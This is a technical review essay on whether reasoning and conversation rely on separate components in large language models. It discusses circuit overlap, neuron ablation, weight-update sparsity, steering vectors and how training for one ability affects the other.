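The intact model's performance is $m$, the circuit's is $m_C$, and the model's performance when every edge carries altered values is $m_\emptyset$. Suppose performance is measured as the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, with $m = 0.8$, $m_C = 0.6$ and $m_\emptyset = -0.7$. Then $F = (m_C - m_\emptyset)/(m - m_\emptyset) = 1.3/1.5 \approx 0.87$, which is above the threshold of 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues set.

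They did this for five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The five formal tasks covered verb agreement, pronoun gender, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, category names ("roses are a type of flower") and plurals of invented words ("one trult, two trults"). The five functional tasks were working out who received a bottle, tracking objects in boxes, remembering an object's colour, giving a war an end year later than its start year, and recalling capital cities.

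If these models had a language network like the brain's, the formal circuits would share many edges with one another and few with the functional ones. To measure overlap, Hanna and colleagues divided the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks, and 0.11 for pairs with one of each. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are nearly the same task.

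Differences in circuit size limit how high this overlap can be. The average circuit for verb agreement contains 0.71% of a model's edges and the one for colours contains 3.00%, so their overlap could not exceed about 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. Hanna and colleagues therefore checked for containment, and found that functional circuits do not generally contain formal ones. They also tested two tasks without sentences, which were simple sums and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal circuits by 0.09 on average, so the shared use of English doesn't fully explain the overlap between formal and functional circuits.

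Every MLP appears in every circuit, and most edges common to all circuits connect one MLP to another, from the bottom of the network to the top. Removing this shared backbone from the comparison at least halved the size of the circuits but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers, was 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 from one functional task to another, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions between the groups. The separation was sharper when they built circuits from whole components or from single numbers in the components' outputs. In the version published in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2026, they conclude that formal tasks probably share a set of mechanisms, though not every task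 needs all of them. This is plausible, but a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, much less than a general grammar module would.

### Four sets of neurons

Han and colleagues looked for separation among individual MLP neurons in much larger models. They used 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and 9 on social reasoning, such as how Ali feels after winning a competition. They tested six chat models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they kept only the problems where the model answered both the original and the altered version correctly, and selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest scores.

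Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their neurons on average, and two tasks in different domains shared 3.0%, using the same measure of overlap as Hanna and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-32B, each task has 1,769 selected neurons. On average in that model, two tasks in the same domain have roughly 390 neurons in common and two tasks in different domains have about 90, while two random sets of that size would have about 2. So the domains are not completely separate, and even tasks in the same domain do not share most of their neurons.

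Han and colleagues then tested the neurons by ablation. For example, they might select neurons using a verb agreement task, run the model on "86 + 15 =", and set those neurons to the values they have on "86 + 16 =". If the neurons carry the difference between the two sums, the model should move towards answering 102. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the neurons came from another task in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from a different domain.

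| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss from neurons of the same domain | Loss its neurons cause in other domains | Loss from neurons of other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 | 3.7 |

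The average of 25.9 gives formal reasoning a lot of weight, because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average of 19 points. The ablation results for social reasoning point in the same direction as the others but are not statistically significant.

The results show a double dissociation between language and formal reasoning. Formal reasoning accounts for 20 of the 38 tasks outside language, so a large effect on it would show in the averages. Unless some ablations improved performance, ablating the language neurons lowered the average score on formal tasks by less than a point, and ablating the formal-reasoning neurons had a similarly small effect on language tasks. This comparison is stricter than one with random neurons, since both sets are the same size and Han and colleagues chose both for their importance to some kind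 of task. They also tested the neurons on different tasks from the ones used to select them, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of a single set of problems.

Language neurons are also common in early layers, but all four sets lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, so removing whole layers would not show that the sets are separate.

### How much do the models need these neurons?

The large losses come partly from the kind of replacement. A value from "86 + 16 =" doesn't just remove information about the right answer; it also supplies evidence for the wrong one. Han and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with average values and with zeros:

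| Domain | Loss with values from the altered input | Loss with average values | Loss with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 | 1.5 |

When the neurons' activations were replaced with average values or zeros, performance in other domains never fell by more than 1.3 points, so the neurons are still specific to their domains. But the model mostly works without them. Removing the information in the top formal-reasoning neurons lowered performance on formal reasoning by 8 points or less, whereas putting misleading information into the same neurons lowered it by 33. Other neurons probably carry much of the same information or compensate for its loss.

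Removing more neurons weakens the separation. The overlaps below are averages over the six models. The losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, use values from the altered input, and weight the four domains equally.

| Share of neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 |
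| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5% of neurons would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the 10.2% overlap reflects real sharing. The most important neurons for each domain are fairly specialised, but the many less important ones are much less so. Removing all of a model's formal reasoning in this way would also noticeably damage its other abilities.

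Han and colleagues set 5% of Qwen2.5-32B's MLP neurons to zero, then asked it how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its top language neurons zeroed, the model still explained that the heated band would pull back more weakly, but it made grammatical errors and produced malformed words such as "entangment". With its top physical-reasoning neurons zeroed, it wrote grammatically but concluded that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. These results resemble the contrast between patients who lose language and patients who lose reasoning, but they come from one question put to one model, and the question doesn't involve formal reasoning. They do show that the model can still write several sentences after this much damage.

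### Could the neurons just reflect vocabulary?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social ones mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to those subjects might look like reasoning neurons even if they played no part in reasoning.

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It answered both versions of a problem correctly 77% of the time on language and between 3% and 9% on the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25%. It did worse than guessing because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains, by a ratio of 2.7, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. Han and colleagues conclude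 that the separation depends on the model's ability to solve the problems.

GPT-2 is a weak test of the vocabulary explanation, though, because it barely distinguishes between the answers. Attribution patching scores neurons by how much they push the model from one answer to the other, so the neuron scores on these tasks may be mostly noise, even if GPT-2 has neurons for materials and feelings. A better test would compare tasks with the same vocabulary but different reasoning, using a model that can solve them.

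A more direct check measured how similar the prompts were in wording and meaning. Han and colleagues grouped the 46 tasks automatically, once by shared neurons and once by each of four measures of prompt similarity. They then scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance level. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best similarity measure, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39.

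Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after controlling for similarity, with all four measures of similarity. The effect was 0.14 standard deviations with the sentence measure, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the cruder ones. Similarity in meaning therefore seems to explain a good part of the pattern, though not all of it, and a better measure of meaning might explain more. Shared formats could also contribute, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two solved examples.

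*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) tested whether language and arithmetic share a mechanism for finding structure. A model has to work out which numbers belong together in "2 × (3 + 4)", much as it has to work out which words belong together in a sentence. The study compared arithmetic circuits with circuits for parsing sentences of similar complexity and found no causal interaction between them. This supports a separation between arithmetic and grammar even when the structure is comparable.

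### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies found similar overlap between related tasks. Hanna and colleagues found 0.15 between formal tasks, and Han and colleagues found 9.9% between language tasks. The studies differ mainly in the overlap between unrelated tasks, which was 0.11 in Hanna and colleagues' study and 3.0% in Han and colleagues' study.

The size of the selected sets probably explains much of this. Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits that could perform a task alone, so they included enough edges to reach 85% of the model's performance, which took between about 0.7% and 3% of them. Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of neurons and didn't ask whether these were sufficient. When they widened the selection to 5%, their figures became 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, very close to Hanna and colleagues' 0.15 and 0.11. Neurons and edges aren't directly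 comparable, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but both sets of results are consistent with each task relying on a small specialised core and many shared components.

The two studies also examined different units. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks can use the same MLP without using the same neurons in it. Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP as one component, so they could not detect such a difference. Their rerun with "neurons" doesn't settle whether the tasks use different MLP neurons either, because they used the word for single numbers in a component's output. Each MLP neuron in Han and colleagues' sense contributes to all of those numbers, so two completely separate sets of MLP neurons could contribute to the same ones.

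The choice of tasks also makes a stronger separation more likely in Han and colleagues' study. Three of their eight language tasks test agreement between a word such as "these" and its noun, and nine of their formal-reasoning tasks are arithmetic. Tasks this similar should share neurons. Hanna and colleagues chose five quite different formal tasks, and only one of their five main functional tasks, the one about dates, involves formal reasoning. Because so few of their tasks are closely related, they were less likely to find high overlap within a group.

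Model size might also matter, since Han and colleagues' smallest model was three times as large as Hanna and colleagues' largest. These results don't show whether larger models are more specialised, because the studies used different methods as well as different models. Running Han and colleagues' analysis on an 8-billion-parameter model would test this with fairly little compute.

### What the neurons do and don't explain

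These results make it hard to assign conversation to the MLPs and reasoning to the output projections, as Shao and Wu do. Han and colleagues found their formal-reasoning neurons inside the MLPs, and those neurons have almost no effect on grammar. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included every MLP, whether the task was formal or functional. Han and colleagues' study shows that MLPs contribute to reasoning in a specialised way, but it doesn't show that output projections are unimportant for reasoning, because it didn't examine attention.

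Both studies also test only very brief reasoning, in which the model reads a problem and has to answer immediately. Some items take more than one operation, such as "149 + 577 + 205 =", but none requires the long written solution that a model produces for an AIME problem. A reasoning model has to choose a method, keep track of results and notice mistakes, and these abilities might depend on different neurons. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, so their sets would miss a neuron that contributes only earlier in the text, for instance while the model reads the numbers.

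Neither study tests conversation. The language tasks cover grammar, word forms and word meanings, which are the lowest of the three levels of ability that people might call conversation. In Han and colleagues' study, the ability closest to conversation is social reasoning, which had the least convincing separation. Comforting someone who has lost a competition takes grammar, social reasoning and often some knowledge of the world, so a model would presumably use several of the four sets at once.

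The comparison with the human brain is also uncertain for logic. Han and colleagues group logic with arithmetic and code because they assign all three to the brain's multiple demand network. But Kean and colleagues found that people use other brain areas for deduction, and *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) cites their work as evidence of a separate brain network for abstract formal reasoning. If so, a model that used the same neurons for logic and arithmetic would differ from the brain, even if its neurons divided cleanly into the four domains.

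### Other ways of dividing a model

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, used an algorithm to find the domains. They recorded each neuron's activity on a large mix of requests in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The algorithm then grouped neurons with requests to make the neurons in each group as active as possible on that group's requests, while preventing any group from becoming too small. Groups for programming, mathematics and writing appeared repeatedly. When the algorithm used more groups, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing.

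The method can't show that these modules are separate, because it assigns every neuron to exactly one group, whatever else the neuron does. It also relies on neurons' activity, and the main results include no ablation. A simple classifier identified the category of a request 82% of the time from the activity of 15 modules in the largest model. But its accuracy was still 79% with modules from a standard clustering method, so the exact boundaries between modules don't seem to matter much.

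*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) compared remembering a fact with working something out. The recall task used questions such as "What is the capital of France?", and the reasoning task used puzzles in which a model infers the grammar of an unfamiliar language from examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the components for recall lowered accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning, while disabling those for reasoning lowered it by 3% on recall and 14% on reasoning. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, but there were only 30 questions of each type, so each of the larger drops amounts to four or five questions.

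Their account of where the components lie is also inconsistent. They conclude that early layers handle recall and deeper layers handle reasoning, but their list of consistently specialised layers assigns layers 1, 2 and 18 to reasoning and fifteen others, as deep as layer 25, to recall. Even separating recall from reasoning wouldn't separate conversation from reasoning, since people often ask chatbots for facts.

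Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, come closer to multi-step reasoning, because they tested models on written solutions to GSM8K problems. They selected individual weights instead of whole neurons. For each weight $W_{ij}$, they multiplied its size by the overall size of the input it receives, $X_j$:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert$$

Researchers listed the weights with the highest scores on mathematics problems, removed any that also scored highly on reading comprehension or general knowledge, and set the weights left on the list to zero. When they skipped the removal step, the model lost its other abilities along with mathematics.

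Christ and colleagues nearly eliminated a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's ability to solve GSM8K math problems by setting between 1.5% and 1.8% of its weights to zero. Reading comprehension and general knowledge declined about as much as when the same number of random weights were removed. The same weights mattered for other math problem sets, and the results were similar in four more models with up to 8 billion parameters. The weights were spread roughly evenly over the layers, so this ability, too, isn't located in one part of the network.

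However, the contrast is only a single dissociation, and difficulty could explain part of it. A GSM8K solution needs several correct steps in a row, while the reading and knowledge questions are multiple choice. Removing the same number of weights at random harmed mathematics much less, so the choice of weights matters. Testing the model on short sums would have shown whether it had lost arithmetic itself or only the ability to carry out a solution with several steps. In the published example, the damaged model's solution to a GSM8K problem was incoherent as well as wrong.

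Christ and colleagues also strengthened the selected weights instead of removing them. Multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised GSM8K scores by 3 to 6 points without affecting scores on the other tests. This is modest evidence that the weights contribute to mathematics and aren't merely fragile. Their only test of conversation was MuTual, a set of multiple-choice questions about dialogues. MuTual scores hardly changed even after ablations that ruined scores on every other test, which suggests that the models had been guessing from the start.

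## Does training for reasoning change different weights from training for conversation?

If reasoning and conversation used separate weights, training a model on mathematics should change different weights from training it on chat. Researchers can check this by subtracting the weights before training from the weights after it, as Shao and Wu did for each kind of matrix. So far nobody has found two separate sets this way. Both kinds of training change weights in almost every part of the network, and the weights they change overlap more than chance would predict. But a list of changed weights is also weaker evidence about where an ability sits than it first seemed.

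### Small changes in nearly every matrix

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of each model's weights unchanged, including 86% of R1-Zero's after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning on example replies left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

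The paper counts preference tuning as reinforcement learning, so its list covers training for conversation as well as for mathematics. Preference tuning left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, while reinforcement learning on mathematics left 68.5% unchanged in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Changing only a small share of the weights is therefore not specific to training for reasoning. The share that changes seems to depend mainly on how familiar the training text is to the model. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while preference tuning on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

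Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer, one tuned on preferences and one trained to reason. In each, training changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every matrix, except for the normalisation weights, which hardly changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues also made a nearly direct comparison of the two kinds of training. They did two runs of the same preference-tuning method, each starting from the same fine-tuned Tulu 3 model. One run used a general mixture of better and worse replies, and the other used correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The general run changed 36.7% of the weights and the mathematics run changed 14.6%. Of the weights changed in the mathematics run, 67.1% also changed in the general run, compared with the 36.7% expected if the two sets were independent.

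Two runs on the same data with different random seeds changed sets of weights that overlapped by 60.5%, again compared with 36.7% by chance. So switching from general requests to mathematics reduced the overlap no more than switching the seed did. The comparison slightly inflates the mathematics run's overlap, because that run changed fewer weights and those may be the ones that change most easily. The general mixture also covers many kinds of request, so it isn't a pure sample of conversation. Still, the experiment gives no sign of a separate set of weights for mathematics.

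### How rounding hides changes

Part of the sparsity comes from the way computers store numbers. Most training software runs the model with its weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A change to a weight $w$ registers only if

$$|\Delta w| \gtrsim \frac{|w|}{256}.$$

At the typical learning rate that Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) used in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, one training step moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 for the change to register, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction, while a weight of 0.0002 has to move by only 0.0000008, so one step is enough.

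Researchers trained five models from three families on mathematics. Each training step computed a change to about 99% of the weights, but about 99% had the same value after rounding. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports a similar figure for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which only 0.4% to 0.5% of the rounded weights changed per step. Training software usually also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes add up, so many more of the rounded weights change over a whole run.

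How many weights change also depends on the optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into weight changes. According to *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), a simple optimiser with one learning rate for all weights changes far fewer of them than the usual optimiser, which gives weights with small gradients a larger step.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate and found that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also counted the changed weights in published models again, using a measure that allows for rounding. By this measure, reinforcement learning had left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The two methods differ, but the exact share of changed weights reflects the training settings as much as what the model learned.

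Rounding could also explain the overlap between the general run and the mathematics run. Changes to small weights are more likely to survive rounding, whatever the training data, but the 36.7% overlap expected by chance assumes that all weights are equally likely to change. Comparing only weights of similar size would show how much of the overlap remains.

Some of the pattern in which weights change would probably remain without rounding. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because small changes do add up in the more precise copy of the weights. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and methods. In one middle layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, depending on the kind of matrix, compared with 37% to 47% by chance. The changes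 fell in the same bands of rows and columns in each run.

But this extra overlap disappeared when they rotated the model's internal coordinates in a way that left its outputs the same. Which weights change therefore depends both on what the model is learning and on how pretraining happened to arrange those coordinates. So whether training two abilities changes the same weights doesn't show whether the abilities use the same mechanism.

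The output projection doesn't stand out in these runs. If the five runs changed similar shares of each matrix, the chance figures imply that they changed roughly 54% of the output projection's weights in that layer, the lowest share among the seven kinds of matrix. The highest is about 64%, for the value projection. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shao and Wu's result, because they measured the size of the changes rather than their number, and studied distilled models. But the output projection may have stood out in their work because of distillation rather than reasoning training in general.

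### The same layers matter before and after training

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, asked which layers a model needs for mathematics and whether training after pre-training changes which layers those are. They used four versions each of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: a base model, a chat model, a distilled model and one trained with reinforcement learning. They tested each version with one layer's weights all set to zero at a time, restoring that layer before removing the next.

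In all four Qwen versions, removing layer 23 lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 the most. In the Llama versions, layers 15 and 18 mattered most. Removing these layers cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, removing any one layer lowered accuracy by at most 10% to 30%, except for the first layers, which the models need to produce coherent text.

The greater difficulty of mathematics can't explain why layer 23 matters so much more than its neighbours, though it might explain why scores fall further on mathematics than on trivia. Layer 23 also stood out at all five difficulty levels in MATH-500. Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning depends on specific layers that become important during pretraining, and that later training refines these layers without changing which ones matter.

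Their sample answers suggest a narrower conclusion. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the question is how many hours she needs for 120 pages. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model correctly worked out that she reads 0.4 pages per minute and that it should divide 120 by 0.4, but it got 2,400 minutes instead of 300 and gave a final answer of 30 hours instead of 5. Without layer 15, the Llama base model also chose a sensible method, but calculated 20 ÷ 8 as 4. These layers may therefore serve calculation, which nearly every problem in the two tests requires, rather than reasoning as a whole. Testing the damaged models on bare sums and on logic puzzles without numbers would help settle this.

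These answers are also the only evidence that the damaged models remain fluent. They are grammatical and on topic, but Nepal and colleagues didn't measure how well the models converse.

This result is a little odd given the weight comparisons, because training changes weights in nearly every layer, yet the same few layers matter far more than the rest before and after it. It is less surprising given Peter Hase and colleagues' finding that the best layer to edit to change a fact needn't be the layer that recalling the fact depends on. Changes in other layers could alter the input to layer 23, or how later layers use its output, without changing what layer 23 does.

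### Using abilities the base model already has

If pretraining builds most of the machinery for reasoning, later training may mainly teach the model when to use it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to build a reasoning model out of a base model and a handful of added vectors:

1. They automatically sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into between 5 and 15 categories, according to the kind of step each sentence performs. Checking an intermediate result is one such step, and backtracking is another.
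2. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its running representation.
3. They let the base model write solutions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category and added its vector to the base model.

The method worked much better for models trained with reinforcement learning than for distilled ones. These are some of the scores on MATH-500:

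| Base model | How its reasoning version was trained | Base model | Base model with vectors | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

Across three mathematics tests, the vectors recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning but only 11% of the gain from distillation. In the reinforcement-learning pairs, Venhoff and colleagues added a vector at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of those pairs, choosing the category at random reduced the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did with no vectors.

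This is good evidence that the base models could already carry out many of the individual steps. But the experiment doesn't show that deciding when to reason, the "when" in the title, is simple or happens in one place, because the combined system still runs the whole reasoning model at every token to find the disagreements and choose the vectors. The base scores are also suspiciously low. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5, below the 7-billion-parameter one at 71.5, which suggests that the larger model often failed for reasons other than a lack of ability. Some of the recovered gain may come from getting it to finish a solution and state an answer.

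Venhoff and colleagues think the low figure for distillation suggests that imitating a teacher gives a model new mechanisms, but they acknowledge that their vectors may be bad at capturing that kind of change. Either way, the figure is another reason to doubt that Shao and Wu's weight comparisons apply to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone.

### How small can the change be?

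Other studies work without a second model. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which they added to the running representation for every token. The vectors raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model's score on GSM8K from 66.0 to 87.2, the same score as training all the weights. They raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model's score from 0.6 to 73.8, compared with 78.9 for full training. The second gain is larger but less informative, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a box, which a base model is unlikely to do before training.

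In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time. Vectors at most layers helped, and many recovered a substantial part of the gain. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", as in "To find the total". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without changing the model, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's improvement.

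The vector at the second-to-last layer also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may stop the model from finishing too early. Most of its effect bypassed attention in the final layer and went through the MLP or straight to the output. Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapters seem similar, with one responding to the word "Wait" and another to single-letter variables and exponents.

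In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) added a small random change to each weight matrix, kept it fixed, and trained only its strength, sharing each strength between many matrices. With 13 trainable numbers in total, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it to only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has less to store during reinforcement learning. Four attempts at a problem, each marked right or wrong, give at most four bits of information, while a worked solution contains many details irrelevant to getting the answer right.

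The gain on GSM8K is less impressive than it looks, because in a second set of results in the same paper, the model scores 88.2% before this training, and training 13 numbers raises it to only 91.8%. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. On MATH-500, training 13 numbers raises the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% for training all 7.6 billion weights.

None of this means that reasoning sits in 13 numbers, or in one vector. The experiment with "To" makes this plain, because it changed nothing in the model, and nobody would say that reasoning is located in the word "To". The word starts the model on a worked solution, and the rest of the network does the work. A made-up model shows how a small switch can control an ability that is itself spread out:

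$$y = s\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_{1000})$$

Let every $w$ be 0.1 and let $s$ be 0.2, so the skill $y$ is 20. Raising $s$ to 1 raises the skill to 100, so changing $s$ alone is sufficient for the whole gain. Setting $s$ to zero reduces the skill to zero, so $s$ is also necessary. Setting any single $w$ to zero lowers the skill by only a thousandth, which would probably go unnoticed. Tests of necessity and sufficiency would therefore both single out $s$, although $s$ only scales what the other thousand numbers produce together.

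The same goes for larger interventions. When Shao and Wu trained a model's output projections and it got better at mathematics, they may have strengthened a control that training many other parts could also have strengthened. Whether reasoning and conversation are separate is therefore two questions, because their controls could be separate even if the mechanisms behind them are largely shared. An engineer who only wants to strengthen one of them might not care whether the mechanisms are shared.

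### Chat vectors

The best-known attempt to handle conversation as a separate change to the weights is *Chat Vector* (2023). It subtracts the weights of the Llama 2 base model from those of the Llama 2 chat model, and adds the difference to a third model, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining in another language:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{further}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

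The aim was for the third model to follow instructions in its new language without repeating all the chat training. The addition makes sense only because both models were trained from the same base, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. A chat vector shows that the effects of training for conversation can partly be transferred to another model and combined with other changes. It doesn't show where in the network conversation sits, because the vector has an entry for every weight.

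*Small Vectors, Big Effects* applies a similar idea to reasoning. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at all layers of one model and inserted them into its relatives. Vectors trained on a base model gave the matching chat model between 55% and 94% of the gain that the chat model got from vectors of its own:

| Model family | From base model to chat model | From chat model to base model |
|---|---|---|
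| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 28% |

Chat training seems to leave in place a good part of the machinery that the reasoning vectors act on, since the vectors should otherwise have done little in the chat models. This fits Nepal and colleagues' finding that base and chat models depend on the same layers. However, vectors from the mathematics version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made the chat version worse. The tests also covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether the chat models could still hold a conversation with the vectors added. Independence could be tested fairly directly, and with little compute, by adding a chat vector and a reasoning vector to the same base model, separately and together, and testing both abilities each time.

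### When training for one ability harms the other

Another way to test independence is to train a model on one ability and measure the other. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained two copies on the same mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions. They then tested mathematics, instruction following (with IFEval), and answering questions in a conversation about a text (with CoQA).

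| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, by similar amounts, but the one trained with supervised fine-tuning lost 27 points on IFEval while the other lost none. So a model can become much better at reasoning without getting worse at conversation, and the loss after supervised fine-tuning must come from the method or the training text. Huan and colleagues found the same general pattern in more than 20 published reasoning models, though those also differ in many other ways.

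The recount by Zhu and colleagues appears to include the same two models. Supervised fine-tuning had changed 81% of the weights and reinforcement learning 32%. These counts don't show that supervised fine-tuning overwrote the weights for conversation. Huan and colleagues offer a similar explanation in terms of activations, which they say drifted further from the base model's after supervised fine-tuning. But their measure of drift is almost the same for the two models, at 38.2 and 36.9, on the tests that don't need much reasoning, which is where the harm occurred. The amount of drift therefore can't explain why one model lost 27 points on IFEval and the other didn't.

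The first model may not have lost the ability. Its score of 1.7 on CoQA is very low for a model that can solve competition mathematics, and the base model's 10.0 isn't much better. Both models may have understood the questions but answered at such length, or in such a form, that the marking program couldn't match their answers to the short reference answers.

Other studies found similar harm and linked it more clearly to following instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested whether reasoning models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. Both distillation and reinforcement learning often made models worse at this, especially when their answers were long, so reinforcement learning isn't always as harmless as in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Simple remedies restored some of the ability to follow instructions but made the reasoning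 worse. *ReasonIF* (2025) tests instructions about the reasoning itself, such as to reason in a particular language or within a certain length. The best open model it tested complied less than 25% of the time, and compliance fell further as the problems got harder.

Training for reasoning could weaken instruction following even if the two abilities shared no components, although the result would look like competition for the same ones. Suppose one part of a model works out solutions, another part controls style, and the two have no weights in common. If a user asks a hard question that takes ten lines of working and wants the answer in one sentence, the model can't both solve the problem and follow the instruction, because the working has to go in the same reply. Training that rewards correct answers will then push the model towards longer replies and make it look as if it had forgotten how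 to follow instructions.

A lack of interference is also weak evidence of separate components. In the earlier example with two neurons, training could strengthen the reasoning pattern without changing the conversation pattern, even though both abilities use both neurons. The improvement on CoQA after reinforcement learning on mathematics might even mean that the two abilities share something useful, or only that the model had learned to give an answer and stop.

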